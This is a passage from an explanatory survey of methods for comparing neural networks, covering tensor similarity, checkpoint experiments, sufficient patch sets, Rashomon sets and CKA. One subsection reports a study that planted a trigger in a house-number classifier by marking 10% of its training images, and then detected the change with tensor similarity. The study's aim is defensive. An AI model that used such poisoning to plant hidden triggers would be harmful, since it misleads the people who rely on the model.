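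### Defining tensor similarity

In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues defined *tensor similarity* as the cosine between the weight tensors of two polynomial networks:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩_M / (‖A‖_M · ‖B‖_M).

Here A and B are the tensors, and M is a *metric*, a rule for how much each combination of coefficients counts in the product.

The central guarantee is that the score is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. This holds because a cosine is 1 only if two vectors point in the same direction, and each polynomial has only one symmetric tensor. The metric must therefore be unaffected by differences between the tensors that symmetrising would remove.

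A positive multiple of a function is not quite the same function. For example, doubling all of a classifier's scores leaves its predicted labels the same but changes its confidence in them.

#### Two metrics

The plain metric symmetrises both tensors, multiplies matching coefficients and adds up the results. The *Gaussian metric* uses the average product of the two networks' outputs when every input is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We don't have to draw any random inputs, because this average has an exact formula. For two quadratic polynomials with symmetric coefficient matrices A and B and no constant input, it is

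2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) · tr(B),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the plain product and tr, the trace, adds up the coefficients of the squared inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues adopt the Gaussian metric because it connects the weights with the networks' behaviour. It resembles the cosine between Fourier coefficients described earlier, which measures agreement between scores on masked states.

The two metrics can give quite different results:

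| First function | Second function | Plain metric | Gaussian metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| x₁² | x₂² | 0 | 0.33 |
| x₁² + … + x₁₀² | x₁₁² + … + x₂₀² | 0 | 0.83 |

In the first row, the functions share one of two equally strong interactions. Symmetrising splits the coefficient of x₁x₂ into two halves, so the plain product is ½ · ½ + ½ · ½ = ½. The squared lengths of the tensors are ½ and 1, so the cosine is ½/√(½ · 1) = 0.71. Neither function has squared inputs, so both traces are zero. The Gaussian metric therefore only doubles the product and both squared lengths, which doesn't change the cosine.

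In the second row, the functions depend on different inputs, and the plain score is 0. But the Gaussian score is 1/3, because the Gaussian product is 2 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1 and the squared length of each tensor is 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3. This score is above 0 because both functions are positive on almost every input and have an average of 1. If we subtracted the average from each output, as a correlation does, the score would be 0.

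The effect grows with the number of squared inputs. The functions in the last row share no inputs but score 0.83. The Gaussian score therefore measures how closely two functions agree, which can be high even if they share no interactions. The plain metric is better for comparing interactions, although a high plain score can also come from a few large coefficients.

#### Parts of a network

The same formula works for parts of a network, such as a *slice*, which contains only the coefficients for one output (for example, the score for the digit "9"). It also works for the change between two versions of a network. If we subtract the earlier version's tensor from the later one's, the similarity between the difference and a second network's tensor measures how closely the second network's function resembles what the first network learned between those versions.

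### Networks with several layers

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) stacks bilinear layers. Each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so *L* layers can produce products of up to 2ᴸ inputs. With three layers and 128 inputs, each output would have 128⁸ coefficients, or about 70 quadrillion, which is too many to write out.

Tensor similarity avoids this by working through both networks one layer at a time, a method based on Dooms and colleagues' work:

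1. Start with a table that compares every input of the first network with every input of the second. An entry is 1 if the inputs are the same and 0 otherwise.
2. For the first layer, compute a new table with a row for each output of that layer in the first network and a column for each in the second. An entry is the product of their two tensors.
3. Use this table to compute the one for the next layer, and repeat until the last layer.
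4. Add up the entries that compare each final output with the same output in the other network. This gives the numerator of the cosine.

The calculation in steps 2 and 3 needs only the previous table. If one hidden unit multiplies *a* by *b* and another multiplies *c* by *d*, their symmetrised product is

½(⟨a, c⟩⟨b, d⟩ + ⟨a, d⟩⟨b, c⟩).

This takes a few matrix multiplications per layer. The same procedure, applied to each network and itself, gives the lengths in the denominator.

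#### A low score does not prove a difference

This shortcut symmetrises each layer separately, so it sometimes misses that two deep networks compute the same function. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ in its first layer and squares it in the second, while another computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in the second. Both output x₁²x₂². But x₁x₂ has no coefficient in common with x₁² or x₂², so both tables contain only zeros and the networks score 0.

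Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately because full symmetrisation would require the entire tensor. They therefore compare only networks that build their tensors in the same way. But both networks in this example fit the same architecture of two bilinear layers, so sharing an architecture is not enough. For deep networks, a score of 1 still proves that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, but a lower score doesn't prove that they differ.

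The exact Gaussian score would be 1 here, because the outputs are always equal. But Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give the layer-by-layer calculation only for separate symmetrisation and do not explain how to include the Gaussian metric.

*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) gives another example in its study of when a function determines a network's weights, apart from reordering and rescaling that don't change the function. A small network can compute the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)² with different sets of weights. We can see why from the second output, which also equals (x₁ + x₂)²(x₁ − x₂)². These results concern neurons that raise a weighted sum to a fixed power, so they don't tell us how often trained bilinear networks have the same problem.

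### Following a network through training

In their experiments, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues mainly compare *checkpoints*, copies of one network saved at different times during training. This tests whether tensor similarity detects known changes.

#### Forgetting a digit

The first experiment used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and a network with one bilinear layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, then added the digits 5 to 9 one at a time. They continued training on all ten digits as a control, then removed the 9s from the training images and later put them back. Each stage lasted 20 epochs.

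Tensor similarity separated the training stages with 9s from those without, most clearly in the slice for "9". After the 9s were removed from the training images, this slice resembled the one from before the network had learned the digit, and its similarity to the slices from stages with 9s was close to zero. The control stage resembled the stage before it, which shows that further training alone did not cause the change. Comparing raw weights separated the stages much less clearly.

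This is good evidence that slices can show which output has changed. However, removing a whole category from the training data is a large change, and it also affects how the network classifies ordinary images of that digit.

#### Learning modular addition

The second experiment used a small bilinear network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks often learn this task through *grokking*, in which they first memorise the training examples and only much later answer new ones correctly.

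The similarity scores divided the checkpoints into three groups, corresponding to the untrained network, memorisation and the final solution. The scores kept changing after the network reached perfect accuracy on new pairs. An analysis of its internal calculations supports this, because the network represents numbers as waves of different frequencies, and the set of frequencies settled only near the end of training. The loss also reached its lowest level around then, so this more sensitive measure of performance showed a real change that accuracy alone would have missed.

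#### Detecting a planted trigger

The third experiment tested the backdoor described in the first section, a small black diamond that makes the network classify a house number as "9". During the second part of training, 10% of the images carried the diamond. The diamond then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues measured how clearly each method separated the checkpoints before this change from those after it. They took the average similarity within the two groups and subtracted the average similarity between them. For example, an average similarity of 0.90 within the groups and 0.66 between them would give a separation of 0.24.

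| Basis of comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity for all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest separation but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity requires no images. The slice for "9" gave a clearer result than the whole tensor, and someone who didn't know which digit the trigger produced could check all ten slices.

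These numbers don't provide a general test for backdoors, because we need an earlier version of the network that we trust, and a drop in similarity shows only that the function has changed, not that someone has planted a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't report the separation after equally long training on clean images. The control stage of the forgetting experiment suggests it would be small, but a direct comparison would be more convincing.

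#### A small language model

The last experiment used a language model with two attention layers and about 2.9 million parameters, trained on roughly 4 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of texts. In a standard transformer, attention uses a function called softmax to determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Softmax is not a polynomial, so this model multiplied two simpler attention patterns instead. Each such layer computes a polynomial of degree 5.

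Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 checkpoints from one model's training. Tensor similarity divided them into several groups, while four other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens also changed throughout most of training, which suggests that the later groups reflect real learning. But the experiment doesn't show what the model learned at each transition.

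One of the four other measures compares the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs. Its disagreement with the Gaussian metric is puzzling, because in theory the two measure the same thing. The random inputs had a different scale, the model normalises its activations before the output, and the layer-by-layer method may not give the exact Gaussian score. Any of these could explain the difference, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't discuss it. Without an explanation, we can't be sure that the additional groups reflect changes in the function rather than in how the layers compute it.

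### Comparing separately trained networks

Checkpoints from one run share a training history, so they usually use their hidden units in similar ways. Comparing separately trained networks is a harder test and more relevant to whether two networks rely on the same interactions.

One experiment on house numbers included a second network, trained from a different random seed on a different subset of the images. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved this network before and after it learned the digit 9 and subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one. They compared the difference with every checkpoint of the original network. The similarity fell when they removed the 9s from the original network's training images and recovered when they restored them. The two networks had therefore learned partly similar functions for recognising a 9.

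Pearce and colleagues give a more direct measure of agreement. They trained small bilinear networks on MNIST digits and divided each digit's coefficient matrix into patterns called *eigenvectors*. The contribution of an eigenvector to the digit's score is

λ · (v · x)²,

where *v* is the pattern, *x* is the image after a first linear step, and λ is the pattern's weight. The eigenvector with the largest weight usually resembled the digit or one of its strokes. Across five training runs, the strongest eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and larger networks tended to agree more.

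This result comes from the weights and doesn't depend on masking, so it is independent evidence that separately trained networks can learn similar combinations of inputs. But the networks had only one bilinear layer and were trained on the same images, and there are few different ways to classify digits. The strongest eigenvector is also only one part of the matrix, so two networks could have similar top eigenvectors and still differ in their weaker ones.

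We could also apply the overlap ratio and strength ratio to the coefficients of two bilinear networks. This would show which pairs of inputs they share, without needing a baseline value or a division into AND and OR effects. The studies described here don't report such a comparison. Two language models would need the same vocabulary, because otherwise their coefficients would refer to different inputs.

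### Can the method apply to standard networks?

Standard language models use softmax and other functions that are not polynomials, so their weights don't give a finite list of coefficients. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this the main limitation of tensor similarity. They argue that polynomial networks are useful for testing interpretability methods even without wide adoption, and that their performance may be close enough to that of standard models to make wider use realistic.

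The evidence on performance is encouraging but limited to small models:

- Dooms and colleagues compared networks with one to four layers on house numbers. The bilinear networks had accuracies of 83.8% to 86.5%, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below networks with ReLU.
- Pearce and colleagues trained language models with about 30 million parameters. A model with SwiGLU, a type of layer common in current language models, reached the same loss as the bilinear one with 6% less training. When both had the same computing time, the difference almost disappeared.
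- In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), Logan Riggs, who also worked on tensor similarity, trained models with about 500 million parameters. The version with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss.

Riggs estimates that the true difference lies between 15% worse and 10% better. His bilinear attention had more parameters than the standard version, and smaller models that used it performed much worse. The models also used a non-polynomial normalisation in part of the attention calculation, so tensor similarity would not apply to them exactly.

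Another option is to turn an existing network into a polynomial one. SwiGLU differs from a bilinear layer only in applying a nonlinear function to one of its two weighted sums. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed this function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train the model. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the function. The attention layers still used softmax, so the whole model was not a polynomial.

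*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives polynomial approximations of networks with one hidden layer, assuming Gaussian inputs, without further training. Quadratic approximations accounted for over 95% of the variation in the outputs of networks trained on MNIST. Adversarial images built from the approximation also worked on the original network, so the approximation captured some of what the network does. We could compute tensor similarity between two such approximations, but the guarantee would apply only to the approximations. Two networks with identical approximations could still differ in the variation that the approximations miss.

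### Gaussian inputs and real data

A random Gaussian image looks like static, with no relationship between neighbouring pixels. Two networks that agree on every real photograph can have a low Gaussian score because they respond differently to static. Other networks can have a high score but disagree on the photographs we care about, if these make up only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simple task, finding the position of the second-highest of four numbers. They trained five bilinear networks for each of nine input distributions and saved 14 checkpoints of each network. They compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on numbers from the same distribution. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one in which the four numbers were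 correlated.

The exception, with a correlation of 0.61, was a distribution in which the last number was always −10. The last number was almost never the second-highest, so the networks learned never to choose it. Many weights then had no effect on the result, but tensor similarity still counted them.

Real data is probably more like this exception than like four independent numbers. In MNIST, for instance, the pixels at the edge of each image are almost always black. Pearce and colleagues found that networks trained without added noise had learned accidental patterns there, using pixels active in fewer than 1% of the images. These patterns hardly matter for ordinary digits, but two networks with different patterns would have a lower tensor similarity.

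Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues would regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because they want to detect mechanisms that ordinary data doesn't activate. Pearce and colleagues provide partial support for this view. They used the edge patterns to construct changes to the image border that made a network misclassify digits. A measure based only on ordinary digits would not have detected this weakness.

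The definition also allows a metric based on real data instead of the Gaussian one. This would give the average product of the two networks' outputs on that data. Since this compares the networks' behaviour, the score would again miss a trigger that the data doesn't contain. The better metric depends on whether we want to know how far two networks agree in normal use or whether they could differ on any input.

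## Comparing input combinations without decomposing the whole output

Interaction lists and weight tensors account for a network's whole output, but two other research groups compare how networks combine inputs without doing so. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, search for small sets of image patches that are enough for a confident prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, measure how much an interaction's strength can vary among models of nearly equal accuracy.

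### Sets of patches that are enough

Jiang and colleagues divide each image into 49 patches and mask patches by replacing them with a blurred copy. A *minimal sufficient patch set* is a set of patches that, when all others are masked, gives the predicted category at least 90% of its probability on the full image, and that contains no smaller set that does so. An image can have several such sets.

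49 patches have far too many combinations to test them all, so Jiang and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps only the five most promising combinations at each step. This search can miss sets, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that most methods fast enough for large inputs return sets that are not the best available.

The next step is *sub-explanation counting*. A sub-explanation is a smaller set of patches within a minimal sufficient set. Jiang and colleagues remove one patch at a time, stop when the probability falls below half of its value on the full image, and count the sub-explanations that remain above that level.

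We can apply this to the three models from the film review, using their scores in place of probabilities:

| Model | Minimal sufficient sets | Single words that keep half of the score, when the pair is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A (AND) | "boring" and "disappointing" together | none |
| B (OR) | "boring"; "disappointing" | – |
| C (separate contributions) | "boring" and "disappointing" together | both |

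Jiang and colleagues call a network *disjunctive* if it has many small sufficient sets, as model B does. A *compositional* network, like model C, needs many patches for full confidence but loses confidence gradually as they disappear. Model A also needs both words, but its score drops to zero when either is missing. A high count of sub-explanations therefore suggests that contributions roughly add up, and strong AND interactions would lower the count.

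The counts also depend on how confident a network is. Suppose each of ten patches adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the right category in two networks. On the full image, the first network gives this category a probability of 99% and the second 60%. Any six patches are enough for the first network, while the second needs all ten, even though both only add up the patches' contributions.

### Results for 13 image classifiers

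Jiang and colleagues tested 13 classifiers on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks belong to an earlier generation, and all but one have only 19 to 28 million parameters. They include convolutional networks (CNNs), which combine neighbouring parts of an image, and transformers, which use attention to combine distant parts as well. This table shows six of them:

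| Network | Type | Accuracy | Sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | older CNN | 76.1% | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | CNN with newer training | 80.0% | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN with transformer-like design | 82.1% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 81.2% | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 79.9% | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
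| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer trained to imitate a CNN | 81.2% | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Swin-T and the distilled DeiT-S are equally accurate, but Swin-T has over 15 times as many sub-explanations. Random starting weights don't explain such gaps. Across three training runs, the count was 6,349 ± 488 for Swin-T and 214 ± 68 for a version of ResNet50.

However, a few images may dominate the averages. A set of six patches has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, so ten such sets have at most 620. ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360 must come partly from images with much larger sets, unless the count repeats some subsets. Jiang and colleagues also note that all the networks use similar features on many images.

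#### Normalisation matters more than attention

To find the cause of the differences, Jiang and colleagues changed parts of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T and retrained them. Reducing the area that a layer can combine lowered the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. They then changed the normalisation, which keeps activations in a similar range. *Layer normalisation* rescales all channels (the sets of activations for each learned feature) together, while *batch normalisation* rescales each channel separately.

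Switching from layer normalisation to batch normalisation reduced the count from 3,090 to 673 in the modified ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in the modified Swin, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point in each. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few large activations dominate the prediction, and they found such channels in both networks.

Distillation had a similar effect without any change in normalisation. DeiT-S had 2,408 sub-explanations when trained normally and 468 when it also learned from a CNN. Two networks can therefore combine inputs in more similar ways because one learned from the other or because both had the same teacher.

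#### The baseline changes the result

Jiang and colleagues repeated the search for four networks with grey patches instead of blurred ones:

| Network | Patches per set, blurred | Patches per set, grey | Sub-explanations, blurred | Sub-explanations, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled transformer) | 5.5 | 6.3 | 254 | 235 |

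With blurred patches as the baseline, Swin-T has 24 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50 and needs larger sets. With grey patches, it has only 6 times as many and needs smaller sets than ResNet50. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T have higher counts with both baselines, but the counts depend heavily on which baseline is used, as AND and OR effects can.

### Testing one network on another's patches

Two networks can have the same number of sufficient sets and rely on entirely different patches. *Cross-testing* checks whether the parts of an image that matter to one network also matter to another:

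1. Compute a heatmap that ranks the parts of the image by their importance to the first network.
2. Start with a blurred image and reveal these parts, beginning with the most important.
3. Record the second network's probability for the category after each step, and average the results.
4. Rescale the average so that 0 corresponds to a fully blurred image and 1 to the original image.

A high score means that the second network becomes confident after seeing only a little of what the first one relies on. Jiang and colleagues report these scores for three of the networks:

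| Source of the heatmap | Tested on VGG19 (older CNN) | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The newer networks do fairly well with VGG19's heatmaps, but VGG19 does much worse with theirs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older CNNs use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. The difference could also arise because newer networks handle partly hidden images better, whichever network's heatmap determined the visible parts.

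Separate training runs account for some of the disagreement. Copies of Swin-T trained with different random seeds averaged 0.87 (standard deviation 0.05) when tested on one another's heatmaps. Swin-T scored 0.75 to 0.84 on heatmaps from networks outside the Swin family. Roughly half of the drop from 0.94 therefore occurs even when the architecture stays the same.

Cross-testing can't distinguish models A, B and C, because both words are equally important to all three. It shows whether two networks rely on the same parts of the input, while sub-explanation counting shows how steeply each network's confidence falls. We could combine the two methods by running the second network on each of the first network's minimal sufficient sets and checking whether the set is also minimal and sufficient for the second. This would come closer to counting shared interactions, but Jiang and colleagues do not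 report such a test.

#### Later comparisons

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared minimal sufficient sets of pixels and found that their size and position differed between architectures. ConvNeXt and the EVA transformers differed most from the others. Misclassified images had larger sets, so a comparison of two networks can depend on the proportion of images each gets wrong.

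*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found a similar divide between architectures in heatmaps from networks that model judgements of image authenticity. Heatmaps from different architectures correlated weakly to moderately on average, much less than heatmaps from the same architecture, although they agreed strongly on some images.

Related transformers agree more closely. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that three vision transformers generally focused on similar parts of objects. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained a program to produce heatmaps for one vision transformer, then applied it to another. These heatmaps lost less accuracy when transferred than heatmaps optimised separately for each image, and briefly adjusting the program to the new network recovered most of the loss. The test included only correctly classified images, on which we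 would expect more agreement.

These results count against the strong convergence claim that all good networks for a task combine inputs in the same way. Training method and normalisation can make equally accurate classifiers behave quite differently when parts of an image are missing. But the results don't contradict the narrower finding that language models share some strong, simple interactions. All the language models in that comparison are transformers, so they differ less in design than these image classifiers do. Two networks could also share their strongest interactions and still have very different numbers of sub-explanations.

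### Interaction strength among equally accurate models

Li and colleagues ask how much two models' interactions could differ if the only requirement were that both models perform well. They study a *Rashomon set*, which contains all models of a given type whose loss is at most ε higher than that of a reference model.

To measure an interaction, Li and colleagues shuffle one input feature's values across the dataset and record how much the loss rises. They do this for each feature separately, then for the whole set *I* at once. The *feature interaction score* of model *f* is

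FIS_I(f) = φ_I(f) − Σ φ_i(f), summed over every feature i in I,

where φ is the rise in loss. If shuffling age raises the loss by 0.02, shuffling prior offences raises it by 0.05, and shuffling both raises it by 0.10, the score for the pair is 0.03.

This gives one number for the whole dataset, whereas an AND or OR effect is specific to one input. It also requires the correct answers, because it measures loss. For three or more features, the formula subtracts only each feature's individual effect, so the score still includes interactions between pairs.

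The choice of loss can create an apparent interaction. Suppose a model correctly predicts x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent and each has a variance of 1. Shuffling either feature gives a mean squared error of 2, and shuffling both gives 4, so the score is 0. With the root-mean-square error, which Li and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the score is 2 − 2√2, or about −0.83, although the model only adds the features.

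#### Searching for models with different scores

Finding every good model is impossible for most networks. Li and colleagues start with one trained network and look for altered versions that perform almost as well:

1. Multiply one feature by a number slightly above 1 before it enters the network.
2. Keep increasing this number until the loss exceeds the limit, then continue with smaller steps to locate the boundary more precisely.
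3. Repeat the search with numbers below 1, and then for every other feature.
4. Combine the multipliers for two or more features and calculate the interaction score of each resulting model.

Two multipliers can each stay within the limit but exceed it together. Li and colleagues plot this excess as a sign that the features interact.

The search covers only a small part of the Rashomon set. For example, if a network adds up its features without combining them, multiplying the features by constants cannot make them interact. Li and colleagues argue that a rescaled version of the reference network can represent any other good model, but their proof shows only that the models' losses match, and two models with the same loss can compute different functions.

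#### Predicting reoffending

One experiment used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether they would reoffend. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and compared their search with two alternatives, networks trained from different random seeds and networks with deliberately altered weights. These are the ranges of scores for three pairs of features, multiplied by 1,000:

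| Pair of features | Rescaled inputs | Altered weights | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and race | −0.89 to 2.07 | −0.26 to 0.11 | −0.008 to 0.006 |
| Prior offences and juvenile crime | −6.80 to 2.59 | −0.19 to 0.22 | −0.021 to 0.019 |
| Gender and current charge | −13.62 to 3.71 | −0.35 to 0.21 | −0.020 to 0.016 |

Li and colleagues present the wide ranges in the first column as an advantage of their search. Across all 15 pairs of features, these ranges were about 77 to 480 times as wide as those from retraining the network with different seeds. So models of similar accuracy can have very different interaction strengths, even though retraining hardly changed those strengths.

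The small range of scores across seeds is only weak evidence of convergence, because for every pair of features it includes both positive and negative scores close to zero. The retrained networks may be similar only in that these features hardly interact, and even the direction of the remaining effect may differ between them.

To compare two particular networks, we could score every pair of features in each and compare the results directly. The range of scores across a Rashomon set instead shows how far two networks' scores could differ without much loss of accuracy. Good models may still converge, but the range shows that good performance alone need not make them do so. If independently trained networks agree, their training or data must therefore make some of the possible solutions more likely than others.

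#### Other ways to sample good models

*Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) compares scores for single features and pairs under several sampling methods and values of ε. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, proposes a method that works with any reference model and loss function. It is meant to return a small number of valid models that rely on their inputs in different ways. This is the opposite of joint extraction, which favours descriptions with more in common. A sample chosen for variety shows how valid models can differ, but it can't be used to measure how much two ordinary training runs differ.

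*CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the search to several types of model but measures only the importance of single features. Even among decision trees of similar accuracy, the importance of some features ranged from none to the highest of all. Two of these features appear to record a defendant's number of prior offences, with different cut-offs. One tree can use the first feature and another tree the second to capture much the same information, but comparing the trees feature by feature would show a disagreement.

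## How shared interactions compare with CKA and other representation measures

The comparisons described so far use networks' outputs or weights. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses their hidden activations, and it can give the opposite result for the same two networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed using CKA to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They found that it reliably matches corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, while an older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), does not.

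### How linear CKA works

To calculate linear CKA, the most common version, we choose one layer in each network and run both networks on the same inputs. We put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average from its entries. The formula, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives it, is

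CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

We can also start from XXᵀ and YYᵀ, two tables with a number for every pair of inputs. The number is large and positive if the two inputs produce similar activations. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine between these tables. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons because the size of the tables depends only on the number of inputs.

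CKA stays the same if we

- change the order of the neurons;
- rotate or reflect a layer's activations;
- multiply all of a layer's activations by the same number;
- add a constant to a neuron's activation on every input.

CKA can change if we multiply only one neuron's activations by a constant. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a similarity measure should stay the same under every invertible linear change. Some researchers wanted this because the next layer could undo such a change without affecting the output. Kornblith and colleagues objected that if a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, almost any two layers would then count as equivalent. They also pointed out that such changes affect training.

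### What each method requires

| | Linear CKA | Shared interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Data from each network | Activations at a chosen layer | Scores for one output on masked inputs |
| Choices | Layers and a set of inputs | Input variables, baseline value, target output and threshold |
| One comparison covers | Two layers, across many inputs | One input and one output |
| Runs of each network | About 10,000 for a stable score | 1,024 per input with ten variables |
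| Meaning of a high score | The two layers arrange the inputs similarly | The two outputs respond similarly when parts of the input are missing |

The figure of 10,000 comes from *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which tested how many ImageNet photographs CKA needs. Most versions of CKA gave stable results with about 10,000, but one that depends more on small differences between similar images needed 30,000.

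With too few inputs, even unrelated layers can have a high CKA. If two layers have 1,000 neurons each and all their activations are independent random numbers, their CKA is about 0.95 on 50 inputs and 0.09 on 10,000. This is because every input resembles itself in both layers, and with few inputs these self-similarities dominate the similarity tables. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets the self-similarities to zero. It also processes the inputs in small batches, because the ordinary method must keep the activations for the whole dataset in memory.

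Shared interactions and CKA need similar numbers of runs. The 20 prompts that Lou and colleagues took from each dataset required 20,480 runs per model, about twice as many as a stable CKA score. But those runs are used to explain 20 predictions, while 10,000 runs for CKA cover 10,000 inputs and can provide the activations of every layer. CKA also requires choosing which layers to compare. A network with 32 layers and one with 48 have 1,536 pairs of layers, each with its own score.

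### Same activations, different interactions

Two small networks show how the methods can disagree. Both take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and have a hidden layer with three activations: x₁, x₂ and their product x₁x₂. One network computes AND, and the other computes OR.

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden activations in both networks | AND network | OR network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
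| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AND network outputs its third activation, and the OR network adds the first two and subtracts the third. Their hidden activations are identical, so CKA is 1.

With a baseline of 0, the four rows are also the masked states of the input (1, 1). The AND network has one AND effect of 1 for the pair, and the OR network has one OR effect of 1, so they share no interactions. If we used only AND effects, the pair would have an effect of 1 in the AND network and −1 in the OR network. Chen and colleagues' definition would count this interaction as shared, while Lou and colleagues' would not.

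CKA's result is correct for the hidden layer, which contains the same information in both networks. The networks differ in their output weights, so comparing hidden activations cannot reveal the difference. Klabunde and colleagues allow for this case, noting that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer unless the final layer accounts for the difference.

### Same interactions, different activations

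Now suppose both networks output AND, but the second has 10x₁x₂ as its third activation and multiplies it by 0.1 at the output. The outputs are the same on all four inputs, so the networks share their only interaction. The overlap ratio, strength ratio and kappa are all 1.

To calculate CKA, we subtract the column averages and multiply the columns of the first network with one another:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
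|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The squares of these entries add up to 3.5625. For the second network, the entries for the third activation are 10 times as large in the row and column and 100 times as large in the corner, so the squares add up to 5,727. For XᵀY, only the last column is 10 times as large, and the squares add up to 108.75. The result is

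CKA = 108.75 / (√3.5625 · √5,727) ≈ 0.76.

Removing the third activation from the second network gives a stranger result:

| Third activation in the second network | Can the output layer compute AND exactly? | CKA with the first network |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | Yes | 1 |
| 10x₁x₂ | Yes | 0.76 |
| None | No | 0.94 |

CKA is higher for the network that has lost the information needed to compute AND than for the one that computes it perfectly. CKA depends on how much each activation varies, not on whether the output uses it, and x₁x₂ varies less than x₁ or x₂ in the first network.

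A measure that stays the same under all invertible linear changes seems better for the rescaled network, because it would give 1. But with only four inputs, it would also give 1 for any two three-neuron layers in which no neuron is a linear combination of the others in its layer and a constant. Kornblith and colleagues pointed out this problem.

### Applying CKA to outputs

We can also calculate CKA from outputs instead of hidden activations. If each network has one output, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two outputs. For the AND and OR networks, the correlation on the four inputs is 1/3, so CKA is 1/9.

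When CKA is computed on two networks' scores for all masked states, it equals the squared cosine between their Fourier coefficients, leaving out the constant coefficient. For the two networks with three-word inputs in the section on similarity scores, the cosine was 0.81, so CKA would be 0.66.

Squaring removes the sign, so a network that outputs AND and one that outputs −AND have a CKA of 1, although their interactions have opposite effects. Klabunde and colleagues give a similar reason not to use representation measures on classifiers' outputs. Reordering the neurons usually doesn't change these measures, but each output of a classifier has a fixed meaning. If one network labeled every 3 as a 9 and every 9 as a 3, but otherwise gave the same scores as another, their CKA could still be 1.

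### Do interactions show what happens inside a network?

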